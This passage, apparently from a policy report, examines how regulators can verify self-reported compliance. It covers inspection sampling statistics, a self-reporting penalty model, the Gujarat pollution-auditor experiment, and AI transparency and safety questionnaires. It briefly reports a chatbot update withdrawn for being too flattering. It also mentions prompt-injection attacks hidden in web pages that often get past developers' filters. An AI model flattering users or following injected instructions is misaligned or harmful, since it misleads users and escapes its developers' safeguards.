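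The health check ended because the government reorganised its regulators. The Healthcare Commission closed on 31 March 2009, according to its report for that year. Its successor, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), came from a merger of the health care and social care regulators, according to *Using quality indicators to predict inspection ratings*. "Periodic reviews" were to replace the health check, according to HSJ's *All Regulation/inspection articles*. The merger is not evidence of whether trusts' declarations had proved reliable.

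The new regulator had even more reason to be selective. *Intelligent Monitoring?*, a study of the CQC's statistical tools, reports about 1,400 inspectors for 30,261 providers, or more than 20 providers each. The CQC is still working out how to choose which ones to inspect. The King's Fund (2025), a health think tank, included a chapter on risk-based regulation in an evidence review for the CQC's latest attempt to rebuild its approach.

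### Correcting a baseline with a random sample

Suppose a regulator asks 1,000 providers whether they comply with a standard, and 900 say yes. It picks 100 of the 900 at random, inspects them and finds that 20 do not comply. Because every one of the 900 had the same chance of selection, the regulator can expect about 20% of the whole group to fail. Its estimate of the number that truly comply is

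900 × (1 − 0.20) = 720.

Another random 100 might have contained 15 failures, or 26. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.078,

or about 8 percentage points either way. The share that truly complies is therefore probably between 72% and 88%, which is about 650 to 790 of the 900 providers.

The regulator can now correct its baseline. If the 100 providers that admitted a failing were telling the truth, 72% of the industry complies, compared with the 90% that claimed to. The reporting gap is 18 percentage points, with a range of about 11 to 25.

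The precision depends mainly on how many providers the regulator inspects and hardly at all on the total number. With 9,000 declarations instead of 900, a random sample of 100 would give nearly the same margin of 8 points, which makes sampling especially useful in large industries. But halving the margin takes four times as many inspections, and estimates for small groups within the sample are poor. If the 100 inspections were split equally among four regions, the margin for a region with the same failure rate would be about 16 points, so the regulator could not reliably say which region was worst.

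The correction applies to the group, not to any one uninspected provider, and it is only as accurate as the inspections. If inspectors miss a quarter of the failing providers they visit, the true failure rate is about 27%, not 20%, and only about 660 of the 900 comply.

Inspectors are more likely to miss problems when providers can prepare. *Accounting for failure*, a study of risk-based regulation in the NHS, quotes an informant who described hospitals "rolling out the red carpet" for inspectors and sending less presentable people away for the day. The Healthcare Commission's unannounced visits helped counter this.

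### Why failures in a sample chosen for risk cannot be scaled up

Suppose the regulator instead uses complaints and other data to choose the 100 most worrying of the 900 providers, and finds that 50 are failing. Scaling this up to 450 failures among all 900 would probably overstate the total, because the regulator chose these 100 for looking worse than the rest. The inspections alone establish only that at least 50 of the 900 are failing, since the other 800 could in principle all comply or all fail.

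To fill in the missing part, the regulator can inspect a random sample of the other 800 and keep the two groups separate:

| Group | Providers | Inspected | Found failing | Estimated failing in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for risk | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Others, sampled at random | 800 | 80 | 13 | 130 |
| Total | 900 | 180 | 63 | 180 |

An estimated 180 of the 900 providers were failing. Of the 180 inspected, 63 (35%) failed, but applying that rate to all 900 would give about 315. That is too high because the inspected providers include all of the risky ones but only a tenth of the others.

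The same caution applies to the report that the Commission downgraded half of the trusts it inspected. If the rates were 60% for trusts chosen for risk and 40% for the random group, the estimate for all English trusts is

0.12 × 60% + 0.88 × 40% ≈ 42%.

This is lower than half but still high for a system that began with boards' own declarations.

Targeted inspections nevertheless find more failing providers. In the example, they find 50 per 100 visits, while random ones find about 16. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) treats screening, the choice of whom to inspect, as separate from rating. A regulator that visits only the providers its screening flags will catch more failures this year, but it won't know how good its screening data are, because it never inspects the providers that weren't flagged.

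### When admitting a fault pays

Inspections can also change what providers report. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out a simple model of the decision. Someone who has broken a rule can admit it and pay a penalty *r*. If they stay silent, the authority examines them with probability *p*, and they then pay a larger penalty *s*. A person who cares only about the average cost will admit the fault if

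*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

Suppose admitting a fault costs a provider £50,000, and hiding it costs £400,000 if an inspector finds it. With a 10% chance of inspection, hiding the fault costs £40,000 on average, so the provider stays silent. Once the chance rises above 12.5%, hiding it costs more than £50,000 on average, so the provider admits it. The regulator could therefore encourage providers to admit faults by inspecting more often, raising the penalty for hiding a fault, or lowering the penalty for admitting one.

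The penalties can be non-financial, so for an English trust *r* would include the lower rating and bad publicity that followed an admission. A trust that expected only a 12% chance of inspection would have had reason to admit a fault if being caught hiding it was more than about eight times as bad as admitting it. The Healthcare Commission made admissions slightly less damaging by publicly welcoming the number of boards that had acknowledged problems.

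Kaplow and Shavell also allow for mistakes by inspectors. If an inspection finds a real fault only half the time, the 20% chance of inspection in the example becomes a 10% chance of being caught, and providers again do better by staying silent. A superficial inspection programme can therefore fail to encourage honesty even if inspectors visit many providers.

The regulator gains from honest reports because it no longer has to inspect firms that admit a fault. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms break a rule and the regulator inspects 10% of firms. Without self-reporting, it makes 100 inspections. If it sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, breaking the rule costs a firm as much as before, but all 200 offenders come forward and the regulator inspects only 10% of the other 800, or 80 firms.

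In a version of the model with several offences, the authority should most often examine people who report no offence, and should not examine those who admit the worst offences, because they have nothing more serious to hide. A regulator that sends inspectors mainly to providers that report problems discourages honest reporting, as in the earlier example of the nursing home that reported every fall.

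The model fits healthcare imperfectly because a fine does not correct a failing such as a dirty ward. The regulator still has to make sure the trust fixes what it admits to, and the trust may regard this follow-up as part of the penalty. Forgiving admitted offences, or penalising them very lightly, would also lead to more offences even if reports were honest, because in the model people break a rule when they gain more from doing so than they expect to lose in penalties.

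Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why people often don't report their own violations. They think the discount for admitting a fault is often too small. Some offenders underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, while others correctly judge that an inspector is unlikely to catch them. Some don't know they have done anything wrong, like a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance.

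A board cannot admit a failing it does not know about, but penalties may give it a reason to look. In an evaluation that the Healthcare Commission paid for, many English trusts said that having to make a declaration had prompted them to tackle poor performance. The evaluation relied on trusts' own accounts, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the declarations, and only 58 trusts answered its final questionnaire.

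### Factories that hire their own auditors

A regulator that cannot inspect enough providers may ask them to hire outside auditors. The High Court of Gujarat introduced such a system in 1996 for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each year an auditor visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its pollution and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

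Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work, despite the system's sensible safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate that they had to renew every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed a false report.

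Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those fees, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and mostly reviewed them as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 factories for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the existing one. The reform had four parts:

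- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

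Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what the colleges found at the same factories soon afterwards.

### What the re-checks found

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in their boiler exhaust. Most readings (73%) were just below the limit, at 75–100% of the permitted level. The re-checks found no such cluster, and 59% of their readings were above the limit. If the cluster had arisen because factories spent only as much on pollution control as they needed to pass, or because officials set the limit at a level most factories could meet, the re-checks should also have found it.

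The auditors had apparently made up many of the figures, choosing ones that would pass without attracting attention. Even some very clean factories received readings just below the limit, probably because inventing a number was cheaper than measuring one.

The next table includes the results for all air and water pollutants. The percentages for all pollutants are approximate because they are sums of statistical estimates.

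| | Factory hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between auditors and re-checks, all readings | 29 points | 5 points |

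The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reformed system than when the factory had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from better auditors joining the reformed system. The same firms evidently knew how to measure pollution accurately but did so more often when they were not working for the factory.

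The reform combined several changes, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise their timing. Higher fees alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings. Random re-checks would also have been less effective if factories could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

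### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again at factories under both systems. Factories under the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group account for part of the result. Capping them lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine, such as those factories' long records of violations.

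The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 points, which could be chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, and most of them still exceeded the limits afterwards. This makes sense because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. The regulator sent a closure notice or cut off a factory's power or water in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

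Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They call the numbers far from definitive, partly because the costs exclude some of what factories spent to cut pollution.

### When an outside report shares the bias

Hired auditors' results differed from re-checks by 29 points, about as much as the 27-point median by which doctors overstated their adherence to guidelines. The measures are too different to compare closely, but hiring an outsider did not guarantee a more accurate answer. The auditors in Gujarat were legally separate from the factories but still had a financial reason to report what the factories wanted.

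This creates a problem for anyone who uses audits to measure how far self-reports depart from practice. If *R* is the provider's figure, *A* is the auditor's and *M* is the true one, the reporting gap is

R − M = (R − A) + (A − M).

Suppose factories claim that 90% of their readings are within the limit, hired auditors report 85%, and the true figure is 56%. The claims are only 5 points above the audits, so the factories seem almost honest. But the claims are 34 points above the true figure, and the audits are 29 points above it. Agreement between a provider and its auditor is therefore weak evidence that either is right, unless somebody has also checked the auditor.

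Conflicts of interest also appear in richer countries and more concentrated industries. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

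The reform would need changes in other settings. A financial auditor may take months to learn a large company's accounts, so reassigning auditors every year would be wasteful, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms. They also warn that the results might have faded after two years if the re-checkers had begun to collude with the auditors. A regulator that adopts the system would therefore have to check some of the re-checks too, though a small random sample should be enough to show whether they are still accurate.

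## Questionnaires answered by AI companies

AI developers also answer questionnaires about their own practices, but the organisations that send them usually cannot inspect a company or penalise a false answer. Two indexes base their scores partly on these answers. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures how much companies disclose. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades how responsibly companies develop AI. Answering is voluntary. Only 7 of 23 companies agreed to submit a report for the transparency index in 2025, and 5 of 9 completed the safety index survey in 2026.

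### Three editions of the transparency index

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that companies can adapt to many tasks. The transparency index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company manages that use.

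Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how the index's method changed. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers searched for public information about ten companies. In 2024 they asked 19 developers to write their own reports, and 14 did. In 2025 they asked 23, but only seven agreed, so the researchers wrote reports for another six that they considered too important to leave out.

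| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who wrote the reports | Researchers | Developers | Developers (7), researchers (6) |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Much of the improvement in developers' transparency scores in 2024 came from asking them for information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that developers disclosed information they had not previously made public on an average of 16.6 indicators. For three of them (AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer), this new information accounted for roughly half of their points. Some disclosures were that a company did not do something. For example, several developers clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. They may not have used it in 2023 either,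 so the higher scores are evidence that the public knew more, but not that companies had changed how they built their models.

A transparency index measures disclosure itself, which avoids one problem in the earlier cases. A nursing home can report few falls while its residents fall often, but an AI company that publishes what it spent on training a model has done what the index measures. The figure could still be wrong, and the researchers' scoring process has no step for checking it.

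### How a company earns a point

Each indicator has a definition and notes on what would satisfy it. For the indicator on model capabilities, a company earned the point in 2023 and 2024 for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. The 2025 version requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically worked on during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

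A company that wrote "Our model can draft, translate and summarise text" would probably have earned the point in 2024 but not in 2025, because the statement leaves out which of these abilities the company set out to improve. Seven of the 13 companies earned the point in 2025.

The scoring has four steps:

1. Two researchers independently decide whether the company's answer satisfies the indicator.
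2. If they disagree, they discuss the answer until they reach a consensus.
3. They send the company its scores and their reasons, and it has a week to make its first reply. Companies that submitted no report also get this chance.
4. The researchers revise the scores and send the company the final report before publishing it.

In 2025 the two researchers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, which is good evidence that they applied the definitions consistently. But two scorers can agree on an answer that is false, as in the World Management Survey.

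In the third step, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Some of these changes corrected the researchers' mistakes, and others added information. But a company has little reason to challenge a point it did not deserve, so the process is more likely to correct scores that are too low than scores that are too high.

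### What the 2025 scores can be compared with

The average score in 2025 was 40.69. Scores ranged from 14 (Midjourney and xAI) to 95 (IBM). Companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54, more than twice the average of the others.

| Company wrote the report | Score | Researchers wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Anthropic | 46 |
| Writer | 72 | DeepSeek | 32 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Alibaba | 26 |
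| Google | 41 | Mistral | 18 |
| Amazon | 39 | Midjourney | 14 |
| OpenAI | 35 | xAI | 14 |
| Meta | 31 | | |
| **Average** | **54** | **Average** | **25** |

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for why companies that wrote their own reports scored higher. A company can disclose facts that outsiders could not find, such as how it organises its staff, and companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To test the second explanation, the researchers looked at six indicators that an outsider can score from public material, such as a model's terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that took part therefore seem more open in general, but the difference is much smaller than in the full scores, so much of the gap in those scores probably comes from who wrote the report.

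The average score would have been 54 instead of 41 if the researchers had scored only the companies that submitted reports. Including the other six makes the index more representative, but a low score can then reflect a missing report as well as secrecy.

The fall in the average from 58 to 41 is also hard to interpret, because most of it comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. For the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, the published score changes imply an average fall of only 5 or 6 points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

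Even for the same nine companies, the comparison is imperfect. The researchers made several indicators stricter, and they wrote the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own the year before. Companies also changed which model they reported on. For the indicator on open weights (whether anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model), Mistral's answer was about Mistral 7B, an open model, in 2024 and Medium 3, a closed one, in 2025, so it lost the point without withdrawing anything it had already released.

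Some individual answers are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 OpenAI disclosed that Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it disclosed no supplier. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much training data it used. These indicators did not change, so the stricter scoring cannot explain the missing disclosures.

### Disclosing a practice and doing it well

A company earns a point for disclosing a practice, not for performing it well. IBM's 2025 report gives its model's scores on tests covering seven kinds of harm, including violence, deception and leaks of personal information. The scores range from 0.81 to 0.87, and higher is better. Under the indicator's definition, IBM would have earned the same point for publishing much worse scores, and a company that ran better tests but kept the results private would have earned nothing.

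A company can also earn some points without supplying the information. If it doesn't know how much energy it used because it rents computers, it can get the point by saying so and naming the firm that would know. The researchers generally also award the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company explains the restriction. This is fair to companies that lack the information, but it is another reason a score of 95 doesn't mean the public now knows 95% of the important facts.

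The difference between disclosure and performance matters most for security. Eight of the 13 companies earned the transparency index's point for disclosing enough about how they prevent the theft of their models. The MORSECORP case showed that a company's account of its own security can be badly wrong, and the index cannot show whether this is true of any of the eight.

IBM's high score may partly reflect skill at answering. The researchers supplied example answers for the first time in 2025, and almost every IBM answer follows the format of the example. IBM still had to supply the content, and it was one of only two companies to disclose what its flagship model cost to build, which it put at $10 million. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with both IBM and Google, but Wan and colleagues say that these did not affect the results. Readers can partly check this because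 Stanford CRFM (2025) has published the reports for all 13 companies. They can judge from the reports whether an answer deserved its point, but they usually can't tell whether it was true.

Companies have given several reasons for withholding information. Anthropic told the researchers that information on 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Google argued that details of its training data could help someone tamper with the data, and that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets. These reasons could plausibly justify withholding some technical details, although the researchers usually asked for less than a competitor would want. Both companies disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that indicator, so security concerns do not rule out all disclosure about security.

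The reasons companies gave for refusing to take part at all were weaker. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. Wan and colleagues do not say which company gave which reason. One company said that it was not an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. A third said that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

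### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The AI Safety Index covers more than disclosure. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Three companies received an F, and Mistral scored the lowest of them.

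Most of the evidence was public, including company documents, news reports and the results of outside tests of the models. To fill the gaps, the institute emailed a survey to the companies in April 2026. It describes the survey as having 35 questions, although the published version has 34:

| Topic | Questions | Example of what the survey asks |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | 16 | Whom can employees report concerns to, and does the policy protect them? |
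| External testing before release | 6 | Which outside organisations tested the model, and how much access did they have? |
| Use inside the company | 3 | Did outside tests finish before staff began using the model widely? |
| Safety practices, frameworks and teams | 9 | Has the company practised its response to an emergency? |

Most questions are multiple choice, so, unlike the factory managers, respondents can see which answer looks best. The institute also tells companies that it will publish their responses. Publication may encourage companies to slant their answers, but it lets employees and outside researchers spot false ones.

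Three of seven companies completed the survey in July 2025. In July 2026 five of nine did: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, though xAI had answered in the past. Companies can also skip questions. Questions about whistleblowing make up almost half of the survey. Google DeepMind and Z.ai said that their whistleblowing policies had not changed since the previous year and skipped the rest of these questions, so only three companies gave new answers on the topic.

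The institute acknowledges that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume official reports are truthful. Its experts can compare an answer with public evidence, but they have no right to see a company's records or question its staff.

### Who counts as an independent evaluator

The survey asks whether companies hired independent organisations to test their most capable public model for dangerous abilities before release. In 2026 the institute refined its questions to ask whether each organisation has financial ties to the company, has a role in the company's governance or depends on the company for business. These questions are better than asking only whether the tests were independent, because a company can no longer rely on its own definition of independence.

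In one answer, OpenAI named six organisations as having no governance ties to it, but only three as having no financial ties and no significant commercial dependency: the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities. In another answer, OpenAI said that METR had early access to the model in question, GPT-5.5, but chose not to evaluate it directly because it had limited capacity and other work with OpenAI. That leaves the two government bodies as the only evaluators that tested GPT-5.5 directly and had none of these ties. OpenAI also said that some government findings stay private, so the public may not see the most independent results in full.

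To check this answer, an auditor would need OpenAI's contracts with each evaluator, a record of payments, and each evaluator's accounts, which would show what share of its income came from OpenAI. OpenAI gives evaluators free credits to use its models and does not count these as a financial incentive, because evaluators mainly use them for the tests. That seems reasonable if evaluators have no other use for the credits, and usage records could show whether they do.

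Google DeepMind said that it pays evaluators for their time and has measures to ensure that payment does not depend on their conclusions. A contract could confirm this, but an evaluator might still be lenient to win more work, like the factory auditors in Gujarat. An auditor would therefore also want a list of every evaluator that Google DeepMind had used over several years, with the results each one reported and why the company stopped using any of them.

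### What would confirm the other answers

The survey asks companies how far they have implemented their safety frameworks, which are published policies on what a company will do if its models become dangerous. Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", the highest option. Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. Z.ai had not published a framework.

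These answers do not show that Google DeepMind is the most careful of the five. A company with few or vague commitments can fulfil them all more easily than one with many precise ones, and OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard to itself. The outside experts graded OpenAI's published framework slightly higher than Google DeepMind's, but they did not grade how well either company followed its framework. Google DeepMind also qualified its claim, writing that it had implemented everything required by the policy and "the risks we have detected". If its tests missed a risk, some necessary safeguards might not be in place.

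An auditor could check the claim by dividing the framework into separate commitments, choosing some at random and asking for records of each. For example, if the company had promised to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, the auditor would ask for a list of models and choose which test reports to read. The auditor would also need to run or repeat some of the tests, because a company that never detects a risk can truthfully say it has dealt with every risk it detected.

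Z.ai made the strongest claims about emergencies. It said it could return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also claimed to have held a full live drill and to have a written emergency plan, with a named commander and staff on duty at all hours. Dated logs from the drill and the servers would be good evidence that the test happened. A surprise exercise would be better because it would show whether the system works when staff have not prepared. For example, an assessor could phone the duty officer at 3 a.m. and time how long the company took to replace a model.

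OpenAI ticked none of the specific options on emergencies but cited a real example, its 2025 withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. Outsiders can check a public event more easily than a claim about a private drill, but one successful withdrawal does not establish that the company could complete another within 12 hours in a more serious emergency.

The survey also includes a question on whether a company released the same version of its model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind said no, and chose the option for companies whose documentation describes every later change. In a comment that partly contradicts this answer, it wrote that the summary document for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention the changes, which it called very minor. It argued that its fuller report on an earlier model, 3.0 Pro, met the standard.

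The published table lists the same answer for OpenAI, word for word, including the reference to "3.1 Pro". OpenAI has no model of that name, so this looks like a copying error, and OpenAI's real answer is unclear. An auditor could check whether any company released the same model it tested by comparing the two versions' digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a model's weights. If the codes matched, the weights would almost certainly be identical.

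As with countries' low self-scores, a regulator can probably believe a company's unfavourable answers and save its inspections for the favourable ones. For example, Z.ai said that it had commissioned no independent testing before release, and OpenAI said that it had not trained GPT-5.5 on dangerous tasks to see how harmful the model could become. Neither company had an obvious reason to invent such an answer.

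### Missing answers and credit for replying

The five companies that completed the survey have the five highest overall scores. They average 1.8 on the institute's scale, where 4.3 is an A+ and 0 is an F, while the four that did not reply average 0.6. Completing the survey may have raised their scores by giving the experts more evidence of good practice. But companies with large safety teams have more to report and more people available to fill in a survey, so they would probably have scored higher anyway.

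xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh does not settle the question either. The company stopped answering the questionnaire, but the institute also found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. The institute would also have found none if xAI had such a team but had never described it publicly. The institute says it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice.

Companies also get direct credit for replying, because completing the survey is one of the 37 indicators. It is one of ten in the area of information sharing, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. The experts choose their own weights, but if they weighted the ten equally, full credit for replying would be worth

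4.3 × (1/10) × (1/6) ≈ 0.07

points. This is too little to affect most of the ranking, but Z.ai, which replied, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. The same area includes credit for signing voluntary commitments and for reporting to the G7 group of countries. Replying does make a company more transparent, so the credit is defensible in a measure of information sharing. It is less defensible in an overall grade for safety, since a company can reply without doing anything to make its models safer.

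Another indicator, which is harder to justify, gives credit to companies that endorse a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company could run excellent safety tests and still disagree with the ban, so the indicator partly measures agreement with the institute. If no company endorses the statement, the indicator lowers every grade but leaves the ranking unchanged.

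The outside experts partly protect against this bias, because they assign the grades and can give the indicator little weight. But the institute chooses the experts, the questions and the evidence they see. It did not publish the individual experts' grades, but it did publish the evidence and the survey responses, so a reader who distrusts its views can use the companies' answers and ignore the grades.

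Companies have used their answers to criticise the questions. The survey asks which forms of retaliation against whistleblowers, such as dismissal or demotion, a company's policy explicitly prohibits. OpenAI objected to the wording, replying that its policy forbids all retaliation and that the law already treats dismissal, demotion and pay cuts as retaliation. The objection is reasonable, because a short general ban may protect employees as well as a long list does.

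A company may also fail to follow a well-written policy. The institute rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but concluded that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from criticising the company. A regulator that wanted to know how Meta treats critics would have to read the agreements that departing employees sign and interview some of those employees without Meta present.

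## What AI developers must report to governments

Governments also ask AI developers about their safety practices. Unlike Stanford University or the Future of Life Institute, some governments can punish a false answer. The schemes range from a voluntary questionnaire with no penalty to European Union (EU) rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

To compare the schemes, suppose a developer says of a new model, "We tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and the result was below our danger threshold." The developer may never have run the test, or may have run it on an earlier version of the model. The claim could also be true but misleading, if the test was too weak to reveal what the model can do.

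### The G7 questionnaire

In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of an initiative called the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 later asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its mostly wealthy members on policy, to find a way to monitor whether companies applied the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025.

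The first version of the HAIP reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* gives the full list. A developer could make the claim about biological weapons in reply to a question on how it tests whether a model is ready to leave development. Another question asks whether the organisation uses independent outside experts to evaluate risks, and how. Some items combine several questions, so a company can answer the parts that suit it and skip the rest. One such item asks about risk metrics, channels for reporting incidents and rewards for people who disclose problems.

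The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete. That is probably enough time to collect a company's existing policies, but not to find out whether its staff follow them. Organisations should leave out confidential information. At the end, the respondent ticks a box to confirm that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD then publishes the report. The form mentions no procedure for checking answers and no penalty for false ones.

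A company loses nothing by not replying. Bogen and colleagues note that 17 organisations took part in the task force that helped develop the framework, but fewer than half of them submitted a report. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did reply, according to an OECD press release (2025). By late November 2025 there were 24 reports, nine from Japanese organisations and seven from American ones. Eighteen of the reporting organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

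### What the first reports contained

In September 2025, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 of the reports and described its findings as preliminary. Many organisations said they tested their models by attacking them, and most said they combined numerical measures with expert judgement. Large technology firms described the most advanced practices. Few other organisations had made much progress with technical tools for labelling AI-generated content, such as watermarks.

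The press release announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence shows only that the developers who volunteered to reply said they were taking such steps. The finding about large firms has the same problem, because a company with a big policy team can describe its practices in more detail even if those practices are no better.

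The same analysis also found that few organisations disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report this in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research that 30 countries and several international bodies advise on. A developer might document a filter meant to stop a model from following malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Checking that control against outcomes would mean measuring how often such instructions still work. Developers' own figures, cited in the update, suggest that an attacker with ten attempts succeeds about half the time. A company could truthfully report on the G7 form that it has safeguards against these attacks without revealing that they often fail.

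Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports and found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described testing programmes but rarely gave results, such as error rates. The answers were general partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" The reports were also hard to compare because 13 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages.

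The companies under the most public scrutiny did not always give the most detail. Some developers of the largest models referred readers to documents they had already published and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. A link can lead to a fuller answer, but the company can change the linked page later, which makes the report less useful as a baseline.

Several participants told the OECD that filling in the form had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their technical staff, lawyers and executives. They strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, because a ranking could penalise honesty. The objection is reasonable while nobody checks the answers, since a company that admits it has no emergency plan would rank below one that falsely claims to have one. If somebody verified the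 answers, the company making the false claim would risk the lower ranking.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that each report show which parts an outsider has audited, who did the audit, when, and what they found. This would let a reader trust some answers more than others without requiring every company to pay for an audit.

The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the form in May 2026. It is simpler and has separate questions for companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that use other companies' systems. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and a preparatory school. The changes should make the reports easier to compare, but the OECD did not mention verification in its announcement. Reports submitted by 1 September 2026 will go into the next review, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting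 Framework*.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

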